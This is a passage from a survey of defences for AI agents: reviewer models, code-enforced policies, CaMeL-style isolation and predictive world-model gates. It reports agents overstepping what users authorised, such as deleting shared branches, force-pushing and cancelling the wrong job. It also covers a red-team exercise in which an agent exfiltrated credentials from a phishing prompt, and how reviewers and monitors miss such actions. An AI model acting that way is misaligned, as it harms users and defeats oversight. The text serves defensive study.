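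Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Asking users fewer questions, each about a larger decision, may work better. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of that gap is presumably because plans need changing more often, but people were at least reading them. Google's browsing agent in Chrome asks only before sensitive steps, such as opening a banking site, signing in with a saved password, making a purchase or sending a message (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

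### A second model as reviewer

A second model can review every action without getting tired. Its decisions depend on the text it receives and the rule it applies.

Task Shield, from December 2024, is an early example that mainly tests relevance. A model extracts the instructions from the user's messages, the agent's plans and the tool outputs. For each instruction *e* from the agent or a tool, it gives a score between 0 and 1 for how much *e* contributes to each of the user's tasks *t*, and then adds up the scores:

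score(*e*) = Σ ContributesTo(*e*, *t*), over every user task *t*.

If a tool call scores 0, Task Shield blocks it and reminds the agent of the user's goals. Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The strongest of three standard attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4o agent and 2.1% of the time with Task Shield. Under that attack, Task Shield also raised the share of user tasks the agent completed from 50.1% to 69.8%.

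GPT-4o is long out of date, so these rates are mostly of historical interest. But the decision rule is weak whichever model is used, because it allows any action that contributes at all to the user's request. If a user asked an agent to clear out old invoices, for example, the rule would allow it to delete the accounts department's archive.

Injected text can also mislead the reviewing model. Task Shield has to read tool outputs to extract instructions from them. Chrome's User Alignment Critic, which Google announced in December 2025, avoids this by receiving only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. If it rejects an action, the planning model tries again, and repeated failures can return control to the user. Parker gives no error rates for it.

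Auto mode has a similar design but puts more weight on authorisation. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file searches and other calls that can't change anything run without review, as do edits inside the project folder. For most other actions, a reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, which could sway the reviewer toward approval, and tool outputs, which could contain injected text. Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

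The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a second, slower check, in which the reviewer writes out its reasoning. The reviewer's instructions are to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. The deletion would pass Task Shield's rule because it contributes to the request. Auto mode's rule blocks it because the user may have meant only the local copies. The agent then receives the reason for the block and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

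### How well auto mode reads consent

In Anthropic's original tests, auto mode had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, a standard 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9 to 30%.

Both figures depend heavily on the second stage. The quick first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Adding the slower second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through roughly ten percentage points more of the dangerous actions.

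In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might have said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change. The reviewer took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites existing history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks outweighed the benefits in every version it tried.

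An independent stress test, summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, targeted this weakness by placing permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted ones. Some of the missed actions were probably of kinds that aren't sent to the reviewer, but the miss rate was still 70% among the kinds that are. The test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and deliberately hard cases, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The results suggest that auto mode's performance depends heavily on how clearly users say what they want.

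Anthropic has since given the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public. After this change, the miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps.

It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users choose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

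Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing to block. The effect of a reviewer is clearer in the results for OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic commissioned this test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

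*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests authorisation separately from the danger of the action. Each scenario keeps the action fixed and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund is permitted while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. A reviewer that always blocks or always allows the action gets half the cases wrong.

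Two of the eight reviewers made no mistakes on the 160 test cases: Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a written policy. Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. It filters for harmful content, and an unauthorised refund doesn't look like harmful content. So capable models can apply explicitly written permissions, but most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined came from cases where the user hadn't spelled out the permission.

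Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Jing and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on 1,215 requests from public access-control examples, and it wrongly approved one and wrongly denied ten. Requiring a second reviewer, Safeguard, to agree eliminated the wrong approval but blocked another 171 lawful requests. They also found that a broken reviewer can look very safe if every blocked action counts as a success. When they asked a smaller model for a detailed structured answer, it gave no usable decision in about three-quarters of cases, and the software blocked all of those actions.

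### Written policies that code enforces

A model may judge the same action differently from one run to the next. Ordinary code that enforces a written policy gives the same result each time, and an injected instruction can't change how it applies the policy.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. In its example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The transfer to the son goes through without a question, but the agent would stop and ask before paying a new colleague called Bob. The rule uses family membership as a rough substitute for knowing which Bob the user meant.

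With hand-written rules, AgentSpec detected over 90% of a coding agent's risky programs. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark, so the result shows that AgentSpec's rule language can express known risks. It doesn't show that users will think of the right rules, and an action that matches no rule goes ahead. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for a robot agent, they had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, so nearly all of the interventions were justified but 29% of the hazards got past.

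*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite default, blocking any call that no rule allows. A model writes the policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. For the invoices, the initial policy might allow the agent only to list the contents of one folder. After the agent has seen the file names, the model can propose an update that allows it to delete certain files.

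The update is risky because the tool output may contain an injection. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing new. Any other update requires approval. Permission to delete the invoices is an expansion, and so is permission to email them to the address in the white text. The solver reliably flags both, but it can't tell which one the user wants. Someone still has to decide, although in the AgentDojo tests only 6% of updates needed a decision.

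*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised Progent's update mechanism because hostile tool output could loosen the limits. The solver check addresses this if whoever approves looser limits is careful.

On AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial policy alone reduced it to 2.5%. The main experiments simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of permissions. The solver therefore never stopped an update, so the low rate must reflect how well the model wrote narrow policies. Shi and colleagues prove that permissions can't grow without approval, but these results don't show how well people would decide which expansions to approve.

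Many rules that people care about are hard to express as restrictions on tool calls. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write in instruction files for Claude Code. An automated classifier estimated that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, but human annotators agreed with only about a third of the matches it found. For instance, a rule never to commit secrets depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect.

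*AgentTrust* checks an agent's actions using 170 rules and an optional model. It first undoes common disguises, such as a delete command hidden in a variable, and then allows the action, warns about it, blocks it or refers it for review. The model judges ambiguous cases, which go to review if it can't be reached. The verdicts were right in 95.0% of the author's own 300 scenarios. They were right in 96.7% of another 630, but only after changes to the rules, so this wasn't a test on unseen cases. The rules mostly concern how dangerous a command is in general, so they do little to distinguish deleting the files the user meant from deleting the wrong ones in the same folder.

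In *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026), the agent must submit a structured statement of what it intends to do and why, and software checks that statement against a policy and the true state of the system. This can catch an agent that tries to shut down a critical database because it has misunderstood what the server does. In their prototype for cloud infrastructure, policy rules blocked 93% of the unsafe proposals and consistency checks rejected the rest. But "intent" here means the agent's stated purpose, and an agent that has followed an injection can still state an acceptable one. The check against the system's true state is therefore probably the more valuable part.

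### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Another approach designs the system around where instructions come from, so that no reviewer has to guess their origin. The best-known example is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that CaMeL refines Willison's "dual-LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model plans and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads that data, but it can only return values, not call tools. CaMeL adds generated code, and labels that record where each piece of data came from, so the software can refuse to use untrusted data in a sensitive operation.

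For the invoices, the privileged model might write a plan to list the files, get the date of each invoice and delete those more than seven years old. The quarantined model reads each invoice and returns a date. The white text may influence that model, but it can't make the agent send an email, because the plan has no step that sends one. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) credits this kind of isolation with defeating complex injections.

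*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally defines what such a design should achieve. It compares the agent with a reference agent that executes the same plan but whose model never obeys untrusted content. An injection succeeds if it causes a call that the plan doesn't make or corrupts a value that the plan uses. The definition permits disclosures that are part of the plan, such as the user's free times in a reply about a meeting, because the reference agent makes them too.

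Corrupted values are the harder problem. The white text could make the quarantined model return 2009 as the date of a recent invoice, and the agent would then delete that invoice while following the plan exactly. An attacker may not even need to inject an instruction. *SPA* (2026), which extends the plan-first approach to agents that persist across several requests, gives the example of a false bank account number that redirects a payment.

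The labels could prevent this by forbidding any deletion that depends on an untrusted date. But every date on a supplier's invoice comes from the supplier, so a strict rule would stop the whole task. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that a reviewer should examine these exceptions most closely.

A plan made in advance also works poorly for some requests. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, the tasks are in data that the planner hasn't read. A single model that reliably separated instructions from data would be more flexible, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats both defining and achieving that separation as open research problems. Training and prompting haven't solved it so far. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* cites work in which attacks adapted to their targets got past twelve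 recent defences. Task Shield's figures should therefore be read with caution too, because its tests used standard attacks not adapted to it.

### When the user pastes the attacker's request

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague as part of an internal exercise. The email included a prompt and asked the colleague to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step was to read the user's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

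A check that compares actions with the user's request would not flag this theft, because the request contained it and came from the user. Progent would presumably generate a policy that allowed it, since Shi and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's request is benign. CaMeL would probably include the theft in its plan. A permission prompt might have helped, but the employee had already decided to trust the sender. Anthropic points out that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing, and concludes that only the environment can stop such an attack, through egress control and limits on which files the agent can read.

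That conclusion seems slightly too strong. The employee presumably had no right to send the company's credentials to a stranger, whatever they typed, so the action fails on authorisation even though it passes on relevance and origin. A rule that the user's words can't override could catch it. Auto mode now has "hard denies" for sending code or secrets to outside parties, and a user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Progent similarly lets an organisation set fixed policies that task-specific policies can't loosen.

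Such rules will sometimes block a user who has a good reason for the action. In auto mode, a model still has to recognise that encoded text contains secrets. In Anthropic's original tests, which predate the hard denies, auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out, many of them disguised.

### Vague requests and changing intentions

In the request "Clear out my old invoices," "old" could mean more than a year old or past the legal retention period, and "clear out" could mean delete or archive. If the user hasn't decided which they mean, no reviewer can work it out from the request.

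Auto mode does not treat a vague request as permission for a destructive action. A user once asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name. The rules block this because the job might belong to someone else. With the invoices, the agent could choose the mildest reading and move the files to an archive folder, which the user can easily undo. Asking the user is safer still, but each question adds another approval prompt, and people stop reading those prompts.

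The user may also change their mind halfway through and write, "Actually, keep everything from 2023." Under Task Shield's definition, an action passes if it contributes to any of the user's instructions in the conversation, including the original request. Deleting a 2023 invoice will therefore still pass unless the scoring model takes the later message into account. In Progent's terms, the new message narrows the policy, so the software could safely apply it at once, whereas "Do the receipts as well" would expand the policy. Progent starts from a single request, so a longer conversation would need some way to recognise the user's later messages as trusted.

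An earlier approval can also mislead a reviewer. Some of auto mode's misses happened because the user had already approved a similar action. Tying each approval to particular targets, such as twelve named files, would be safer than tying it to a type of action.

When one agent delegates work to another, it can also become unclear what the user authorised. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore reviews the task when it is delegated, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user wrote.

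A user who asks an agent to delete old invoices often can't say what "old" means until they see which invoices would be deleted. A prompt that reads "Delete old invoices?" gives them almost nothing to judge. A list of 212 invoices, three of them unpaid, would let them decide, but to produce it the software has to work out what the deletion would do before running it.

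## Simulating an action's consequences before it runs

A simulation describes an action's result before the action runs. A simple example is a list of the 212 invoices that a deletion would remove. The deletion tool itself can provide this list most directly, through a preview. Software can also run the deletion on a copy of the files or have a model predict the outcome. A model's predictions are less certain, but they can cover actions that can't be previewed or tried on a copy.

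### Previews and copies

A dry run is a tool's own preview of what a command would change. Git, a program that tracks versions of code, can list the stray files it would remove without removing them. Tools that set up cloud servers can print a plan of everything they would create, change or destroy. A program can also run a database deletion inside a transaction, count the rows that disappear and then cancel the transaction.

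A dry run uses the tool's real code and live data, so it usually shows correctly which items the command would affect, but it reveals little about later consequences. The preview of the invoice deletion would list the files but not the monthly accounts report that depends on them. Files can also change between the preview and the real command, so deleting exactly the files on the approved list is safer than running the search again. Many tools have no dry run, and for some it would be nearly useless. An email preview, for example, would show the text and recipient, which are already in the tool call.

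Running the action on a copy of the system shows more of its effects. If deleting the invoices breaks the monthly report, the report breaks in the copy too, provided the copy includes the program that produces it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, a study by a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology, describes this method with a formula that amounts to

*r* = Eval(Sandbox(*s*, *a*), *P*).

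A sandbox runs the proposed action in a copy of the current state, and an evaluator compares the outcome with the safety rules. An action that breaks a monthly report, for example, may still pass if no rule mentions that report.

The copy also covers only the operator's own systems. It can't include the bank's computers or a customer's reaction to an email. The operator has to replace outside services with stand-ins, since a trial payment would otherwise be a real one, and a stand-in for the bank reproduces only the behavior its developer expected. Making a copy for every action need not be slow, because the operator can use the same snapshot methods as rollback.

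### Predicting the result with a model

ToolEmu, a 2023 research system, replaced an agent's tools with a language model that read each tool's description and the agent's call, then wrote a plausible output. This let researchers test agents on tools that would be risky or laborious to set up for real. A second model judged the resulting transcripts. Such tests can reveal unsafe behavior before an agent is released, but they can't show what a deletion would do to a particular user's folder, because the emulator makes up the folder's contents.

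A world model predicts the state that would follow a given action. In guardrails for LLM agents, it is often another LLM that reads a description of the live system's state and the proposed action, then describes what would change. It can also guess at effects that a copy of the system wouldn't show, such as how a customer might react.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a physics simulator can come with explicit assumptions about when it is valid, whereas the validity of a learned simulator depends on its training data and how well it generalises. It also notes that a summary of the past can be good enough for a task and still omit something that matters for safety. For tidying a folder, "contains old invoices" may be an adequate summary, but it omits a court order requiring the company to keep three of them.

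### Odds learned from past runs

A statistical model can estimate how often runs like the current one go wrong, without simulating individual actions. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a system first released as Pro2Guard, gives the example of a household agent that starts boiling water and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Under the rule, it must not be away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving doesn't break the rule, but the risk of breaking it grows with every minute the agent is away.

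Experts choose yes-or-no questions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The answers, written as a short string of ones and zeros, form the state. The software then counts how often each state led to each of the others in recorded runs. In the example, 31 of 184 recorded moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, so the estimated probability of that change is about 17%.

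Some possible moves may never appear in the records. ProbGuard gives each of them a small extra count α, so the estimate becomes

*P*(*j* | *i*) = (*n*ᵢⱼ + α) / (*n*ᵢ + α*k*ᵢ),

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state *i* to state *j*, *n*ᵢ is the number of all moves from *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of moves from *i* that make sense. Moves that don't make sense, such as a crashed car reaching its destination, stay at zero.

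The resulting table is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The monitor uses it to compute the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when that probability falls below a chosen threshold. In household tests, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion more. In simulated driving, the monitor warned up to 15.8 seconds before a violation at a threshold that raised no false alarms. Each check took about a tenth of a second or less.

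The method depends on the experts' questions. If none of them covers whether a draft contains private information, the method treats a clean report and a dangerous one as the same state. Experts can list the hazards of kitchens and roads in advance, but an office agent's tasks vary much more, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues did not test ProbGuard on them.

### A gate that acts on predictions

A forecast protects nobody until something acts on it. The Harbin group describes the general form of a predictive gate. Let *x* be the context (the task, the current state and the history), *a* the proposed action, *P* the safety policies and *h* the horizon, meaning how many actions ahead the forecast looks. The world model *W* returns three things:

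*W*(*x*, *a*, *P*; *h*) = (*y*, *V*, *e*).

Here *y* is 1 if the model predicts a risk and 0 if not, *V* is the set of policies it predicts the agent will violate, and *e* is a written reason. A gate *G* takes this output and either allows the action or returns it to the agent for revision.

Suppose an agent has to publish a summary of customer complaints, and the draft still contains a table of customers' names. The policies forbid personal identifiers in public documents. When the agent proposes to publish the draft, a good world model with *h* = 1, which covers only the proposed action, returns *y* = 1, the violated policy, and the reason (the table names customers). The gate sends the action back to the agent with this reason. The agent removes the table and proposes publication again. This counts as a new action, so it gets a new forecast. The forecast is now *y* = 0, and the gate admits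 the action.

A longer horizon could give an earlier warning. If the agent is still reading the internal complaints file, and will write the summary next and publish it after that, then publication is at *h* = 3. A forecast at that horizon has to predict both what the agent will write and what it will do with the text.

The example assumes that the world model can read the draft, since it can't detect the names inside from a file name alone. Removing the names may not be enough to hide who someone is. In one of the Harbin group's recorded runs, an agent worked out that an event's organisers could identify an anonymous complainant from the details of the complaint. Whether a document identifies someone depends on what its readers already know, which neither a dry run nor a copy of the publishing system contains.

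Letting the agent revise and resubmit creates another weakness. Suppose the world model wrongly passes a harmful action 10% of the time, independently at each attempt. After five attempts, the chance that one version gets through is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The assumption of independence is too simple, but Wang and colleagues note in their survey that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically.

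In one household test, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching the strip off, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the strip was still live, but this time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

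Blocking can also be dangerous in itself. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that an agent steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by doing nothing. They define a margin ℓ(*s*) that measures how far a state is from failure, such as a bank balance minus the user's monthly living costs. The best that any policy π can achieve from a starting state is

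*V*(*s*₀) = max over π of [min over *t* ≥ 0 of ℓ(*s*ₜ)].

(This *V* is a number, unrelated to the set of violated policies above.) If *V* is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does next. A guardrail therefore has to intervene while *V* is still positive, which may be long before anything visibly goes wrong. The paper's guardrail learns to estimate *V* and to supply a safe replacement action. It was tested in simulated driving and online shopping. Waiting is usually safe for an office agent, but may not be if the gate stops it halfway through moving a customer database.

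### SafePred, SeerGuard and DreamGuard

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case of delayed damage. An agent had to get a software project running and tried to change the version of the Python programming language that the whole computer relied on. This change breaks other programs that need the old version, even though it looks like a harmless upgrade, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

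SafePred uses an LLM to predict an action's immediate effect on the screen and its longer-term effect on the task. It describes the long-term effect in one step because errors accumulate when a model simulates many steps. If the total risk score from the predicted violations is too high, the agent receives guidance and revises both the action and its overall plan.

The researchers tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on two benchmarks, alongside two kinds of safety prompt and HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that judges only the current action. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety policies from 87% without a guardrail to 99%, while HarmonyGuard raised it to 93%. On WASP, which tests prompt injection on websites, SafePred raised the share from 54.8% to 97.6%, and HarmonyGuard raised it to 92.9%. The share of WASP tasks the agent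 completed also rose with SafePred, from 63.1% to 97.6%, probably in part because an agent that ignores an injection can continue its task. Average token use rose from about 133,000 to 248,000 per task, and average time from 79 to 233 seconds.

There is much less evidence on delayed risks, which SafePred was designed to address. Chen and colleagues classify 44 OS-Harm tasks as involving long-term risk, and the unguarded agent already followed the policies in 41 of them. SafePred could improve only the other three, and it did. They also report that SafePred completed 35.0% of these tasks, the same figure as for the whole benchmark, but no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage. Subtracting the short-term successes from the total leaves 11 of 44, or 25%, compared with ten for the unguarded agent.

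*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for agents that operate phones, where one tap can make a purchase. A model first rejects openly malicious instructions. Then, before each tap, it reads the screenshot, predicts the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. Predicting words takes much less computation than generating an image of the next screen, and safety rarely depends on the exact pixels. An unsafe label ends the task, so the agent gets no chance to revise its action.

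The tests used 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks, and compared SeerGuard with no guardrail, a safety prompt and partial versions of itself. The main measure is a cost that counts completed high-risk tasks four times as heavily as refused low-risk ones:

cost = 0.8 × (high-risk tasks completed) + 0.2 × (low-risk tasks refused).

With GPT-5.1 as the agent, SeerGuard reduced this combined score (lower is better) from 0.301 to 0.145. Yu and colleagues also report the score with other weights, so the underlying rates can be calculated. The share of high-risk tasks the agent completed fell from about 37% to 13%, but the share of low-risk tasks also fell, from about 92% to 65%. The combined score does not show this second drop, which is a serious drawback for an assistant in everyday use.

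On a separate test of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, SeerGuard's model was right 76% of the time, compared with 83% for people and 50% for guessing. Each check took about 1.7 seconds and used 3,400 to 3,500 tokens, though these measurements come from only six tasks.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the delay. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, so the check has to cover the earlier ones too. An LLM can reread the whole history before every action, but this gets slower as the history grows. DreamGuard instead keeps a numerical summary of fixed size, which a small neural network updates at each step. The network predicts what the summary would be after the proposed action and derives two scores from that prediction, one for immediate danger and one for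 risk that has built up over the run. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

To set the alarm threshold, Lin and colleagues took *n* safe runs and sorted the highest score from each in ascending order. The threshold is the score at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the false-alarm rate they would accept on safe runs. This works if future runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied the training data, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, with the same thresholds, it caught 76.9% and raised false alarms in 29.4%. An operator would therefore need to recalibrate the threshold on their own agent's runs.

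One ablation removed prediction, so the system scored the present state instead of the predicted one. On a benchmark of security risks, this barely changed the catch rate, which fell from 77.2% to 76.1%, but it raised the false-alarm rate from 9.8% to 25.4%. In this system, prediction mostly helped to avoid false alarms.

DreamGuard doesn't explain why it blocked an action or suggest a safer one, so the agent has little information for choosing its next step. In *DreamGuard*, Lin and colleagues also report that SafePred caught only 33.5% of unsafe runs on AgentDojo and 37.0% on SafetyDrift. They were testing a competitor's system outside the benchmarks it was built for, but the gap from SafePred's original results is a reason for independent tests.

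### Advice, gates and no prediction

The Harbin group ran such a test on the general designs, not the finished products. It compared three settings. In the first, agents had no world model. In the advisory setting, they could consult one and ignore its answer. In the gated setting, the software checked eligible actions and blocked those with a high predicted risk. Four models acted as agents, and each also served as its own world model. They worked on simulated household tasks and on simulated digital workflows with rules about tools, records and information sharing.

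The table gives results on a scale of 0 to 100, in the order no prediction / advice / gate. Safety adherence starts at 100 and falls with each rule the agent breaks. Confirmed safe success is the share of household runs in which the agent finished the task and verifiably passed the safety checks.

| Acting model | Safety adherence, digital | Task completion, digital | Confirmed safe success, household |
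|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

On the digital tasks, the gate improved safety adherence for all four models. Gemini's task completion hardly changed, but GPT-5.6-Terra's fell 4.66 points while its safety adherence rose 5.78 points. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a violation is compared with an unfinished task, which will differ between a travel booking and a compliance filing.

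The household results are worse. Confirmed safe success rose substantially for Gemini but fell for the other three models, although the drop for Qwen was tiny. GPT-5.6-Terra's share of failed actions rose from 6% to 13%. One possible reason is that the world model recommends precautions that the environment doesn't support, as with the power strip that had no switch.

Small differences in the table may be noise. The group measured Qwen without predictions on the digital tasks three times, as a baseline for different world models, and its safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 even though the setup was the same. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is only slightly larger than this 2-point spread, while Terra's is much larger.

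Using a different model as the predictor didn't remove the trade-off between safety and task completion. With Qwen as the agent, a gate based on Gemini-3.7-Flash raised safety adherence by 2.7 points and one based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised it by 3.7, compared with 8.3 when Qwen predicted the results of its own actions. Task completion fell slightly in all three cases. These results give no sign that a separate model catches mistakes the agent's own model would miss.

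The gate also raised average token use on the digital tasks from about 135,000 to 850,000 per task, a factor of 6.31, and on household tasks by a factor of 3.15. The increase comes from the forecasts, the history and policies reprocessed for each forecast, and the agent's revisions. Checking only actions that change something outside the agent's own workspace would presumably use fewer tokens, but the study doesn't measure how much of the benefit would remain.

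### Why advice does so little

In the advisory setting, changes in safety adherence ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 2.6, partly because agents often didn't consult the world model. On digital tasks they consulted it at least once in 25 to 47% of runs, and on household tasks GPT-5.6-Terra never did.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found the same reluctance in nine models that work with images. The agents played simple games such as Sokoban, in which a careless push can trap a box for good, and did navigation and robot tasks. They could try any move in an exact clone of the environment before making it, so inaccurate forecasts can't explain the results. Apart from the GPT-5 family, most models still did worse on average with the clone available than without it.

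Some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones. Across the study, agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received. Requiring agents to simulate didn't reliably help. Qian and colleagues trace the problem to three decisions: when to simulate, how to read the result and how to let it affect the next move. They measured task success rather than safety, and several of their models are now old. However, the Harbin results suggest that newer agents still have the problem.

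When the Harbin agents did ask for advice on digital tasks, they changed their next action about nine times in ten, but their recorded rate of correcting unsafe actions was between 0 and 20%. Some agents used the forecast mainly as reassurance. In one run, an agent preparing to publish a document received a risk score of zero, took this as support for publishing, and did so without another check. The publication was acceptable, but only because of checks the agent had made earlier.

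This is a practical argument for a gate, because the software decides when to simulate and the agent cannot simply ignore the result. A gate also makes the quality of the forecasts more important.

### How far ahead the forecasts reach

The Harbin group measured the forecasts separately by giving seven models the beginnings of recorded runs and asking whether a particular later action would be risky. The horizon *h*, the number of actions ahead, went up to six for digital tasks and three for household tasks. The true label came from the recording, so at *h* = 3 it applied only to the third action, not the two before it.

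Many forecasts were accurate overall but missed a large share of the risky actions, which is possible because most actions are harmless. If five actions in 100 are risky, a model that labels all 100 safe is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero, meaning it catches none of the risky ones. A vendor's accuracy figure for a predictive guardrail is therefore of little use without the recall.

Several models' recall on digital tasks fell sharply after the first action, even where accuracy stayed fairly stable. The models also became worse at naming the policy the agent would violate. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agent environments, lost comparatively little recall, and some results on household tasks recovered when models predicted further ahead. Giving the predictor the full policies for a task could improve recall, but asking it to simulate each step in turn was not consistently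 better than asking about the later action directly.

A missed risk at *h* = 4 can mean that the model misjudged what an action does or that it failed to predict which action the agent would choose. The test does not distinguish between these errors. The second is less serious for a gate, which can still check the dangerous action when the agent proposes it. But that check comes too late if an earlier step has already made the harm unavoidable, as with the Python upgrade.

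### What happens when the predictions are wrong or verified

In one of its tests with deliberately damaged predictions, the group replaced the world model's explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Qwen's safety adherence on digital tasks rose from 85.1 with normal predictions to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The group concludes that safety scores can improve without agents using the content of the predictions.

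That conclusion applies only to the explanations, not to the predictions as a whole. Four of the five kinds of damage, including this one, left the risk judgment intact, so the gate could still block an action the world model rated as risky. Probably, the block itself provides much of the protection and the explanation helps the agent find an acceptable way to finish. In the complaints example, an agent told only that its report is unacceptable may give up or change the wrong part. The pattern varied by model. With Gemini, the unrelated text lowered both safety and completion.

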